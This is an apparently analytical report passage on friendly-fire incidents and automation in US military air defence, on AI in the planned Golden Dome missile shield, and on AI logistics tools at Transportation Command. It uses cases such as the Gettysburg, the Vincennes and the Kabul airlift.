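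The shift changed in the Gettysburg's combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the ship in combat, while the F/A-18s were returning. The new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

It is unclear from the public accounts whether the consoles displayed any warning. Intermittent faults are difficult to display, and old IFF replies can look much like current ones on a screen. But an operator cannot interpret "unknown" without knowing the state of the equipment, because the label could mean that the aircraft did not reply to an IFF query or that the ship failed to send one.

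A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose friendly jets answer a working IFF query 99 per cent of the time and missiles never do. Suppose also that, before any query, the operator thinks a contact is five times as likely to be a jet as a missile.

| State of the ship's IFF | Chance that a friendly jet appears not to answer | Chance that a contact with no answer is a missile |
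|---|---|---|
| Working | 1% | 95% |
| Out half the time | 50.5% | 28% |
| Out completely | 100% | 17% |

In the bottom row, the query gives the operator no information, since 17 per cent is the one-in-six chance the operator started with. An operator who believes the top row applies when the bottom one does will be nearly certain of a missile without any evidence.

The Gettysburg's crew was in a worse position than this, because observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone who is sure of that will take almost any contact for a threat.

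### What people decided

That belief began in the planning. The staff who rehearsed the strike could not recall anyone from the Gettysburg's air-defence team attending. The ship had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets to each other. When commanders reassigned the returning jets to air defence, the Gettysburg's captain was surprised and called his superiors to object.

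The officer running air defence, the tactical action officer and the captain handled the engagement on the ship. Investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology.

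This looks like weak automation bias, because contrary evidence existed and the crew did not use it. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. The carrier's approach controllers were also in contact with the first jet. If the Gettysburg's operators had known that their IFF was unreliable, they would have had an obvious reason to ask the carrier about two contacts descending towards it. Not knowing about the fault probably did more harm than the fault itself, since crews can work around equipment they know is broken.

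Only a minute or two passed between detection and launch. Even so, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be wrong. The shout of "abort" that saved the third jet was an example of such backup. Investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

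The group worked by "command by negation", in which subordinates act on the commander's intent unless a superior overrules them. This is supervisory control of people instead of machines, and it has the same weakness when time is short. Shukla argues that the method suits a force whose systems all work, and that commanders should have tightened procedures once IFF and the data links became unreliable. The argument is persuasive, though the staff could hardly have tightened procedures in response to failures nobody had reported to them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group.

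U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises the lack of training as a group. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. One of the group's officials told investigators that a joint exercise of more than two days would have let them discover what didn't work and try something else. Fatigue may also have contributed, since some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours.

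The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, started 15 training initiatives and tightened its air-defence procedures. Shukla reports that flying fell sharply after the shootdown, which is a serious drawback for a carrier in combat. The Navy replaced the captain in January 2025 but has not said whom it disciplined or how.

### USS Vincennes and the training research that followed

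On 3 July 1988, another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and sending an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings later showed that the airliner had been climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a civilian code.

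The system had the correct altitude and code, but people misread or misreported them, so Kahn and colleagues' description of a crew rejecting a correct identification is slightly imprecise. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airliner's departure airport, because an operator had left the IFF query pointed there. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read changing numbers on a small display and work out the trend themselves. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, attributed the misreading to stress and to the crew fitting new information to their expectation of an attack.

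| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the combat system | Correct altitude and civilian code | Friendly identity missing; IFF replies stale or unmatched |
| What the crew believed | A fighter was descending to attack | All friendly aircraft had landed and IFF was working |
| What might have corrected them | Rereading the altitude and the code | Knowing about the IFF fault and calling the carrier |

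More trust in the system's data could have saved the airliner, whereas the Gettysburg's crew needed to trust their displays less. A general instruction to trust or distrust the machine would therefore have helped one crew and misled the other. Both crews expected an attack and had recently been in combat.

After the Vincennes, the Navy funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, which ran through most of the 1990s. Psychologists put air-defence teams through simulated attacks with ambiguous contacts and studied how they made decisions. The psychologists developed displays that showed the evidence for and against a contact being hostile, and trained officers to look for other explanations of the same facts. They also trained teams to pass on information before being asked, correct each other's errors and review their own performance. Some of this training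 improved teamwork and decisions in simulators.

TADMUS tried to teach much of what investigators found missing on the Gettysburg. The shootdown is weak evidence against the training methods, since the strike group had so little time to practise together. It does show that the Navy can know how to train such teams, and certify them, and still have a team that fails in operation. Certification also applied to the equipment and crew in their intended condition, but the logbook recorded eleven IFF failures a day.

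### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack and that all six crew members had ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. No investigation report appears to be public, and officials have not explained who identified the jets as hostile, what information they relied on, or what help they had from software.

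Without an explanation for the losses, many people blamed Patriot or AI. Patriot was an obvious suspect because Kuwait operates it and because it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. A commentary in New Lines Magazine treated the losses as a warning about AI systems. It asked whether the crew, the software or both had failed to recognise the jets' IFF signals, and argued that the fog of war is a poor excuse for militaries with billion-dollar technology. The Gettysburg shootdown, which the commentary cites, is a good reason to doubt that argument, because expensive networks caused confusion there through stale replies and missing tracks.

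Press reports then pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If they are right, a person fired the missiles, not a Patriot in automatic mode or an AI system. The pilot may have acted on a radar operator's instruction or on a track that software had mislabelled, so automation could still have contributed. Recordings from the cockpit, the radio and the IFF equipment could settle whether it did.

The uncertainty matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. Faulty classification software needs correcting, and if a pilot was not told about friendly flights, coordination with the Americans needs to improve. Restricting Patriot in March 2026 as the Air Force did in 2003, because it seemed the likely cause, would have weakened Kuwait's missile defence during an Iranian missile attack without addressing any error by a fighter pilot. Blaming the pilot too early could be just as harmful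 if the fault lay in the data he received.

First accounts of friendly fire and mistaken shootdowns are often wrong or incomplete. In 1988 the Pentagon at first repeated the Vincennes crew's belief that the airliner had been descending. Central Command's first statement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the ship destroyed, and the public learned most of the details about the second and third jets nearly a year later. For now, the Kuwait losses can be counted as friendly fire but not as automation failures.

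### The drone at Port Shuaiba

On 1 March, a day before the F-15E losses, air defences in Kuwait failed to stop an Iranian drone, which hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a working seaport south of Kuwait City, and killed six soldiers. It was the deadliest attack on US troops in the war. Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the Army's heavily redacted investigation report of nearly 400 pages, which the agency obtained in December 2026.

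The soldiers had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and protective gear. About 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof. The Army found that neither radar nor "other defensive measures" had detected it and that no alarm had sounded. A US official identified it as a jet-powered version of the Shahed attack drone, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026).

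The all-clear at the port raises the reverse of the problem on the Gettysburg, where the crew treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of danger without knowing that the equipment was faulty. An empty radar screen at the port was a sign of safety only to the extent that the radar could detect drones. A clear screen is good evidence that no drone is coming if the radar detects nine in ten of them, but it means very little if the radar detects one in ten. The public findings do not establish how much the all-clear depended on radar. Soldiers told the Associated Press that higher-ranking officers had pushed for the all-clear, according to Inquisitr's summary of the agency's reporting, *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026).

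The Army concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties and that all its bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. Soldiers at the port disagree. One told investigators, "We didn't have anything there", and officers told the Associated Press that their generals knew the site lacked defences against drones. According to Inquisitr's summary, the only American air defence there was a Patriot system poorly suited to shooting down drones. Both accounts could be literally true, since a country can have layered defences that leave one port exposed. But the soldiers' account fits better with the fact that a drone reached the roof without setting off an alarm.

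Port Shuaiba needed sensors that could see small drones, weapons that could stop them, and a stronger building than one with wooden sides. Making crews or software quicker to fire would be the wrong response to the attack. A lower threshold for calling a track hostile catches more threats and hits more friendly aircraft, but it does nothing about a drone that sensors never track. Moving the soldiers back to nearby Camp Arifjan would have brought its own risk, because commanders had dispersed their forces to make them harder to target.

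The public part of the Army's report contains little about what to change. Its investigators set out to establish the facts of the attack, not to look for wrongdoing, and they recommended no discipline. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the strike, has asked Congress for an investigation from outside the military.

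## AI in the command system of the Golden Dome missile shield

Golden Dome is a planned missile shield for the whole United States, which President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. Its command system would have to choose among sensors and interceptors across the country and in orbit, some decades old and some not yet built, whereas a Patriot or Aegis crew mostly works with its own radar and launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon wants to link mainly existing equipment by 2028 to defend against a limited attack, either missiles from a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, depends on newer technology. The Pentagon puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would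 fulfil Trump's entire order.

### What the command system must decide

A person or a program has to decide whether each object the sensors detect is a warhead, whether to fire at it, and if so, when and with which interceptor. Identification gets harder once a missile's engine burns out, because the missile may then release several warheads along with decoys. The *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026) describes both as growing threats. Choosing an interceptor is difficult because each one works only once. Firing early may leave time for another attempt, but the early shot relies on poorer data. Sometimes it is better not to fire, because the object is a satellite launch or debris, or because the interceptor will be needed more for a later missile.

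Detecting a threat does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but think its decision-making has had too little attention. They cite the drones that flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them, but nobody there had the authority to act. A month later, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired at it.

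### What officials have said about AI

In August 2025, officials showed contractors slides in which AI would help integrate existing sensors and interceptors and speed up threat detection and tracking, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). A year later, Guetlein said his office had set up ApexR, a "digital ecosystem" that pools sensor data and uses AI to interpret it (Aerospace America, 2026).

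Officials have been vaguer about who decides to fire. On 14 September 2026 Guetlein said that command could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. His remark leaves open two questions that Gopalaswamy and Dant ask: who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the software may then take on and which it must refuse.

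Trump took a firmer position in April, telling Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions and "I wouldn't allow AI to do it", according to Good Morning America (2026). His statement is consistent with Guetlein's plan if destroying an unmanned warhead does not count as lethal, or if switching on an automatic mode counts as the human decision. It conflicts with the plan if he meant that a person would approve every shot.

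Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, argues that no person should be in Golden Dome's battle management sequence. She bases this on the timelines of hypersonic and massed missile attacks (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

### The 2026 tests and the September call

Nine firms with separate contracts are building the command network together. After a live demonstration, Guetlein said in March 2026 that the network was so far "comparable" to what the Missile Defense Agency and the Army already had, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*.

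The programme has also held two larger tests, one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, told an audience that included AFCEA (2026), a defence communications association, that both were live-fire exercises. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), he says they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over greater ranges than before.

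Guetlein said that the tests showed the command system, sensors and weapons would be effective against threats "as they are currently designed". Outsiders can't check this without knowing how many targets there were, whether any released decoys, and how many interceptors missed. He also called the White Sands test "a fraction" of what the programme must do for 2028. The tests are stronger evidence that the parts can exchange data than that software can pick out a warhead. Data exchange is still worth testing. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) cites a Mars probe lost in 1999 because one piece of ground software used imperial units and another used metric.

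In September the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a tool called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that it would combine radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. Those alerts could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or straight to other software. The unit acknowledges that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", which a missile defence must do to pick out a warhead among decoys. Peck does not explicitly link the project to Golden Dome.

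The call sets a limit of five seconds between the arrival of data and the display of results, with two preferred. The expected load is 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, or roughly three to four hours of normal traffic at once. An attack would probably produce such a burst, so tests should measure the delay under that load. Companies must also show that their tools are faster and more accurate than existing ones. That is a weak standard for software that might feed an automatic response, because a tool can outperform its predecessor and still produce mostly false alarms.

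| Function | Shown or done by late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Command network | One live demonstration and two live-fire tests | Adding interceptors by summer 2027; operation in 2028 |
| AI that interprets sensor data | ApexR set up | Use during operations |
| AI that separates close objects | Call for proposals | A working tool |
| Interceptors in orbit | Ground tests by 12 firms | Flight tests from 2027; first interceptions in June 2029 |
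| Firing without human approval | No test that officials have described | More automation as the threat grows |

The Space Force says it will demonstrate an "initial capability" for orbiting interceptors in 2028, but according to the dates in Breaking Defense (2026), the first actual interceptions will come a year later. Funding problems could delay these plans. In August, DefenseScoop reported that further tests depended on fiscal 2027 funding, most of which relied on a spending package that Congress had not passed. In November, the programme was still running on 2026 money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

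### A time budget for one missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach the United States from Asia. Its engines burn for only about the first three minutes if it uses solid fuel, or four if it uses liquid, according to estimates in the American Physical Society's 2003 study of boost-phase defence. The table below uses these figures for a solid-fuel missile and the five-second limit from the September call. The other entries are round assumptions, since the Pentagon has not published its own figures.

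| Step | Shot from orbit while the engine burns | Shot from the ground in mid-flight |
|---|---|---|
| Last useful moment to hit | 180 s after launch | 1,500 s after launch |
| Detect the launch and form a track | 45 s | 60 s |
| Separate the warhead from decoys | Not needed yet | 600 s |
| Process and display the data | 5 s | 5 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 100 s (400 km at 4 km/s) | 480 s |
| **Left for a decision** | **30 s** | **355 s** |

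An officer with six minutes can look at one track, question it and call a superior. With only thirty seconds, the officer can press a button and perhaps check that an alert meets preset conditions, but hardly has time to work out whether a launch is an attack, let alone reach the President.

Those 30 seconds of deliberation also increase the number of interceptors the shield needs. Without them, an orbiting interceptor would have 130 seconds to fly and could reach 520 kilometres instead of 400. It would cover an area about 1.7 times as large, so keeping the human decision would require roughly 1.7 times as many interceptors in orbit. Keeping human control therefore partly means paying for more satellites, and that choice is easier to make before anyone designs the constellation than after.

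The difficulty in mid-flight is the number of missiles. Twenty arriving together would leave one officer 18 seconds for each, and a hundred would leave less than four. The officer could still approve a plan for the whole group, such as two interceptors for each warhead with ten kept in reserve. Software would then assign interceptors to warheads without the officer approving each shot.

In this example, a commander doesn't have time to fire once, check the result and fire again. Allowing a minute for the check and eight more for a second interceptor's flight, the first would have to launch about three minutes before the decoys had been sorted from the warhead. A commander who wants more than one chance has to fire several interceptors close together, based on the same judgement about which object is the warhead.

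### When four shots are not four chances

Layered defence relies on the low probability that several shots will all miss. If each shot independently hits with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 80 per cent, the chance of a miss is 20 per cent with one shot, while the chance that every shot misses is 4 per cent with two and 0.16 per cent with four.

Interceptor misses are independent only if one miss gives no information about the next. Interceptors that share a radar, a communications link or identification software do not meet that condition. If the software identifies a decoy as the warhead, four accurate interceptors will destroy the decoy instead of the warhead.

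Suppose a shared failure of this kind happens 5 per cent of the time and makes every shot miss. To keep the overall hit rate of a single shot at 80 per cent, each shot must hit 84.2 per cent of the time when no such failure occurs. The chance that all n shots miss is then 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.158)ⁿ.

| Shots at one warhead | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
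| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |

With four shots, the shared failure makes a leak about 30 times as likely, and it keeps the chance of a leak at 5 per cent or more however many interceptors are fired. The top row is the same in both columns, so the two systems would look identical in tests that fire one interceptor at one target.

In an attack with 20 warheads, four independent shots at each would stop them all about 97 per cent of the time, and the chance of all 20 getting through would be practically zero. If the shared fault affects the entire attack at once, the shield still stops all 20 about 94 per cent of the time, but all 20 get through in 5 per cent of attacks.

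For Golden Dome, General Gregory Guillot, who heads U.S. Northern Command, wants to bring "probably a dozen or more" separate command systems together on one screen. This would help with the kind of confusion that left Patriot and the Gettysburg without a reliable air picture, but weapons that now fail separately could then fail together. Guetlein told senators that all components can operate independently, so that the Pentagon can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Components that are easy to replace can still act on the same wrong track, however.

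Gopalaswamy and Dant worry that a single supplier of the decision software would be a single point of failure, and they want open interfaces and a neutral integrator. These measures would address dependence on one company but would not by themselves stop every layer from relying on the same target identification. To prevent that, some layers need different sensors and separately developed software, and the system needs a way to detect when they disagree. Shots at a rising missile offer some independence because they come before it has released its decoys.

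### Authority given before an attack

Since nobody can consider each shot in the first minutes, a commander's judgement has to go into rules written earlier. An invented example might run:

> Software may fire without human approval if two different kinds of sensor have detected the launch, the missile came from a listed area, and it is heading for American territory. The software must not fire at a space launch announced in advance, and it must keep ten interceptors in reserve. This authority lapses after 30 minutes unless the commander renews it.

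Each condition prevents one error but allows another. The list of launch areas protects most peaceful rockets but excludes missiles fired from a submarine in an unexpected place. While a missile's engine is burning, sensors can predict only roughly where it will land, so software that requires a definite destination may lose the chance to fire from orbit. The time limit guards against a repeat of the 2003 mistake, when a Patriot director readied launchers apparently without realising that automatic mode was on. But if the attack kills the commander, nobody may be left to renew the authority, and a strike on leaders is one of the two attacks the first stage of Golden Dome is meant to stop.

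Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds with no person involved because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison supports writing rules early, but it is weaker support for automatic firing, because a false siren only sends people to shelters for a while and the United States has no comparable record of real attacks on its territory to learn from.

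### How far to automate

The arithmetic above strongly supports automating defence against missiles that are still rising and against large salvos. Mistakes may also do less harm than Patriot's did, since hitting a decoy in space wastes only an interceptor. Failing to launch an interceptor may result in the loss of a city.

The rarity of missile attacks weakens the case for using AI to identify them. No country has ever fired an intercontinental missile at the United States, but rockets carry satellites into orbit hundreds of times a year. If software mistook one launch in 10,000 for an attack and saw 300 launches a year, it would raise a false alarm about once in 33 years. Most of its alarms would still be false unless real attacks came more often than that. Two live-fire tests cannot establish an error rate that low, particularly when testers have to guess how the enemy will design its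 decoys.

A false alarm could also lead to escalation. An interceptor fired from orbit might destroy a rocket carrying another country's satellite close to that country's territory, perhaps during a crisis. An adversary that had learned what triggers the automatic mode could set it off deliberately to use up interceptors or to make the United States appear to have fired first.

In September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. An officer using Golden Dome in 2028 could not treat a small number of missiles as a sign of a false alarm, because a rogue state might launch only a few.

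An attack with a handful of long-range missiles leaves people the most time to decide. If North Korea fired five, and ground-based interceptors met them in mid-flight, an officer would have about 70 seconds to decide on each, or six minutes for one plan covering them all. Porter's argument for removing people altogether is weakest in this case. It is stronger for a surprise strike on Washington from a submarine near the coast, because the flight would be much shorter and the people who would give permission would be the target.

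## AI in US transport planning during the Iran war

US Transportation Command (Transcom) moves troops and cargo worldwide for the rest of the US armed forces and takes sick and injured personnel to specialist care. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran held up shipping near the Strait of Hormuz and struck American bases in the region. Transcom's commander, General Randall Reed, explains in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) that the command rerouted aircraft through other airfields and spread its fuel over more sites. Its planners have more time to decide than a missile-defence crew but far more to read, and during the war Transcom used software to do some of that reading.

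### How Maven joins the data

Transcom's tools ran on the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven grew out of a 2017 project to bring AI to combat units, and it is best known for targeting. A Pentagon official said it supported strikes on 13,000 targets in the 38-day air war against Iran, according to Breaking Defense. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington research centre CSIS. Transcom had begun using Maven by 2025, and Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) credits Reed and the operations staff with pushing for it.

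Maven brings flight paths, ship trackers, satellite images and intelligence into one interface. A layer that Palantir calls the Ontology links each dataset to the real thing it describes. A planner might select a transport aircraft on the map and see its position, cargo and destination, and the fuel waiting there, even if four offices keep those records. To do this, the software has to match a flight number in one database with a mission number in another when both belong to the same aircraft. If it matches them wrongly, the planner sees one aircraft listed with another's cargo.

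Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was spreading into supply, readiness and budgets. He adds that the war exposed the need for a better way to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. With fewer systems, staff retype less data and make fewer copying errors. They also lose a crude check, because a mismatch between two separately kept records shows that at least one is wrong.

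### Thirty-three applications in two weeks

Transcom's data scientists and engineers used to work in a different building from the operations staff and receive requests by email. When the war began, the command's leaders moved them onto the operations floor, where they could watch force movements and Iranian attacks on the same screens as everyone else. Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, describes the arrangement in an interview for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). Operators brought problems to the specialists, who had 24 hours to deliver a first working version of an application and then revised it from feedback. They built about 33 applications in the first two weeks, and some were still in use in November.

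Transcom's political adviser was receiving hundreds of pages of State Department cables (diplomatic messages). One tool picked out those likely to affect transport, such as cables about a country restricting flights through its airspace, and summarised them for the adviser. Another tool processed the past 24 hours of aircraft movements and cargo flows. Each morning, Reed could ask what had happened and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said that this used to occupy four or five people for hours.

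Those figures come from the official responsible for the tools, and they measure speed and output. They don't show how often a summary was wrong, how many important cables the tool missed, or whether more cargo arrived on time. The evidence is better for Jigsaw, an earlier Air Force tool. It cut the time needed to plan aerial refuelling from eight hours for six people to three hours. It also saved at least 400,000 pounds of fuel a week, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the Kessel Run* (2022), written by the commander of the unit that developed it. This is also an insider's account, but the fuel savings suggest that the plans themselves improved.

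The four or five people who used to compile Reed's summary probably also did some checking. Someone who gathers figures by hand may notice a flight listed twice or a cargo that nobody can locate. The new tool took over the gathering, but it would make such checks only if its developers had included them. In March, Defense One (2026) warned that the Pentagon's push for faster AI deployment threatened to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data.

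Neither tool orders movements, so people still decide what flies where. But the cable tool selects which cables to include, and staff no longer sift through the pages themselves. Transcom therefore has in-the-loop control over flights, but not over the selection of cables that inform them.

### How an error reaches a movement plan

Suppose a cable reports that a government will allow American transport aircraft through its airspace from Tuesday, except those carrying munitions, and the tool's summary leaves out the exception. A planner routes four ammunition flights through that country and tells the receiving unit to expect its shells on Wednesday. Every later document repeats the route and the date. Nobody notices the mistake until air traffic controllers turn the first aircraft back or the shells fail to arrive on Wednesday. Anyone who had opened the cable could have caught the mistake,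 but if the tool had omitted the cable altogether, nobody would have had a reason to open it.

A record can also mislead people who read it correctly if it is out of date. A depot's entry of 300 shells may have been right on Monday morning, before a unit collected 200 of them. One commercial logistics planner, Navigator, runs inside Maven and draws on the Army's official databases for inventory and equipment status, according to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software*. Connecting databases in this way makes an entry easier to find but no more recent. A screen that refreshes every minute can make a three-day-old count look current, much as old IFF replies looked current on the Gettysburg.

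Shortages of this kind tend to stay hidden, because planners don't send more to a depot that appears full. Pilots, truck drivers and the software in driverless supply vehicles usually have information only on what to deliver and where. The unit at the end of the supply line may be the first to discover that ammunition listed in the database does not exist.

Daws (2026), in *U.S. TRANSCOM deploys randomised AI to secure military logistics*, reports that TRANSCOM has adopted randomised planning to protect its distribution networks from disruption. Staff sometimes catch errors because a plan looks odd. This may become harder if routes vary on purpose, because an unusual route is then a weaker sign that something has gone wrong.

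### A misread fuel delivery

In this invented example, a small airfield has 150,000 litres of fuel and burns 50,000 a day. A message reads "120,000 ordered, 20,000 delivered", but a tool records 120,000 as delivered. The planner wants the next tanker to arrive while the airfield still has a day's fuel left.

| Planning step | Figure in the plan | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the delivery to the stock | 270,000 litres | 170,000 litres |
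| 2. Divide by daily use | 5.4 days of fuel | 3.4 days of fuel |
| 3. Subtract one day for the reserve | Tanker due within 4.4 days | Tanker due within 2.4 days |

The planner books a tanker to arrive after four days. The tanks run dry about 14 hours before it arrives, although the schedule seemed to leave a margin.

The arithmetic is correct at every step, so rechecking it would not reveal the error. Comparing the delivery with the order would be misleading, because the wrong figure matches the order exactly and the right one would have looked suspicious. By the third step, the planner sees only a deadline, not the message it came from.

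Reading the fuel gauge would expose the error. After one day the plan predicts 220,000 litres, but the gauge shows 120,000. If an emergency tanker ordered then takes two days to arrive, the airfield will still have 20,000 litres when it gets there. If nobody reads the gauge until the second day, the emergency tanker will arrive no sooner than the one already booked. The airfield therefore has to check its stock often enough to leave time for a new delivery.

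As with Patriot's false alarms, even a low error rate produces regular mistakes when the volume is high. A tool that misreads the quantity in one message out of 1,000 will make about one mistake a day if it handles 1,000 messages daily. Most of those errors will be harmless, but the tool can't identify the ones that matter without information about what each delivery is for.

### The Kabul airlift of 2021

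The American military had changed planning software during an operation before. In August 2021, the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul as the Taliban took over Afghanistan. Planners at Al Udeid air base in Qatar scheduled the flights with Slapshot, a program from Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit behind Jigsaw. Kessel Run knew that Slapshot could not handle a large surge in missions, but had put off the fix until the following summer to do more urgent work first. When the evacuation increased the number of missions tenfold within days, Slapshot stopped loading.

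Colonel Brian Beachkofski, who commanded Kessel Run, gives this chronology in Air & Space Forces Magazine:

| Boston time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:49 a.m. | A liaison officer in Qatar reports the fault |
| 4:03 a.m. | The outage team starts work |
| 7:09 a.m. | Developers join and confirm the cause |
| 8:28 a.m. | Slapshot crashes completely |
| 8:40 a.m. | Engineers have cleared the files that filled the disk |
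| 9:07 a.m. | They have doubled Slapshot's computing capacity |
| 10:25 a.m. | Developers add a way to display missions in smaller groups |
| 4:06 p.m. | Users in Qatar confirm that the problem is solved |

Loading time fell from three to six minutes to about three seconds, according to Coleman in *Kessel Run’s SlapShot saves lives*. This Air Force account dates the outage to 23 August, a day earlier than Beachkofski does. Developers first tested their changes in a separate copy of the software, while liaison officers sat with the planners and explained what each side needed.

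A second Kessel Run program, C2IMERA, showed commanders what their bases could provide. Its bed field counted hospital beds with medical equipment, but the bases receiving evacuees needed to count cots and blankets. The program also counted meals without recording how many were halal, and it did not track childcare. Reele (2023), Kessel Run's former deputy commander, says in the talk *Steering Towards an Outcome* that the team updated these fields within four days of the request. Kessel Run reported that developers from the contractor Leidos worked on the changes.

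The bed count could have been accurate and still have misled an officer deciding where to send 500 people. Checking the database against the hospital wards would have confirmed the number. Finding the problem required someone who knew both what the field meant and what the officer wanted it for. This is a strong reason to put developers beside users, and a stronger one than speed.

Beachkofski's article credits the software with helping to save more than 123,000 lives, which is too generous. *How airmen used a single Google Doc to save thousands of lives* (Roza, 2023) describes how airmen in Kabul managed landing slots on the only runway with a shared Google spreadsheet. Captain Adam Solomon set it up because he could not spend all day on the phone taking requests. Reele says planners in Qatar would normally have gone back to whiteboards and Excel when their software failed. That would have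 been slower, but nobody knows how many fewer people would have got out.

Ding cites the airlift as evidence that developing software with its users reduces the risk of accidents, but accepts that a single operation proves little. An error might have sent an aircraft out without refuelling support and forced it to land in a country that would not accept its passengers. That would have been serious, but far less serious than launching a missile by mistake.

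Ding also discusses a 1991 failure, in which a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer long enough between restarts for the error to matter. Ding blames the distance between the Army's users and the contractor's developers. Yet Kessel Run, which worked closely with its users, also postponed fixing a known flaw that seemed unlikely to matter soon. Working closely with users did not prevent the failure in Qatar, but it allowed the team to repair Slapshot within a day.

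### What separate testing would add

Independent testers have less reason than developers or users to put off awkward questions, such as what happens when the number of flights increases tenfold. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) has waited years to ask such questions about Kessel Run's software. In fiscal 2020, DOT&E reported that the Air Force would test the new suite fully once it could replace the old system. Four years later, according to DOT&E's *Air Operations Center*, no version had yet had a dedicated operational test, and the office had too little data to judge whether the software was effective.

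Planners at Al Udeid had used Slapshot daily since December 2019, but the same DOT&E report again urged the Air Force to start collecting data on the system's reliability. Without records of failures and wrong outputs, years of use mainly show that people have found ways to work with the software.

There is less public evidence about Maven. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no chapter on it, although other organisations may have tested it. The report attributes some inadequate evaluations partly to a lack of operational testing before early fielding. DOT&E also plans to use data from first working versions already in use. This would suit tools like Transcom's, as long as someone records their errors.

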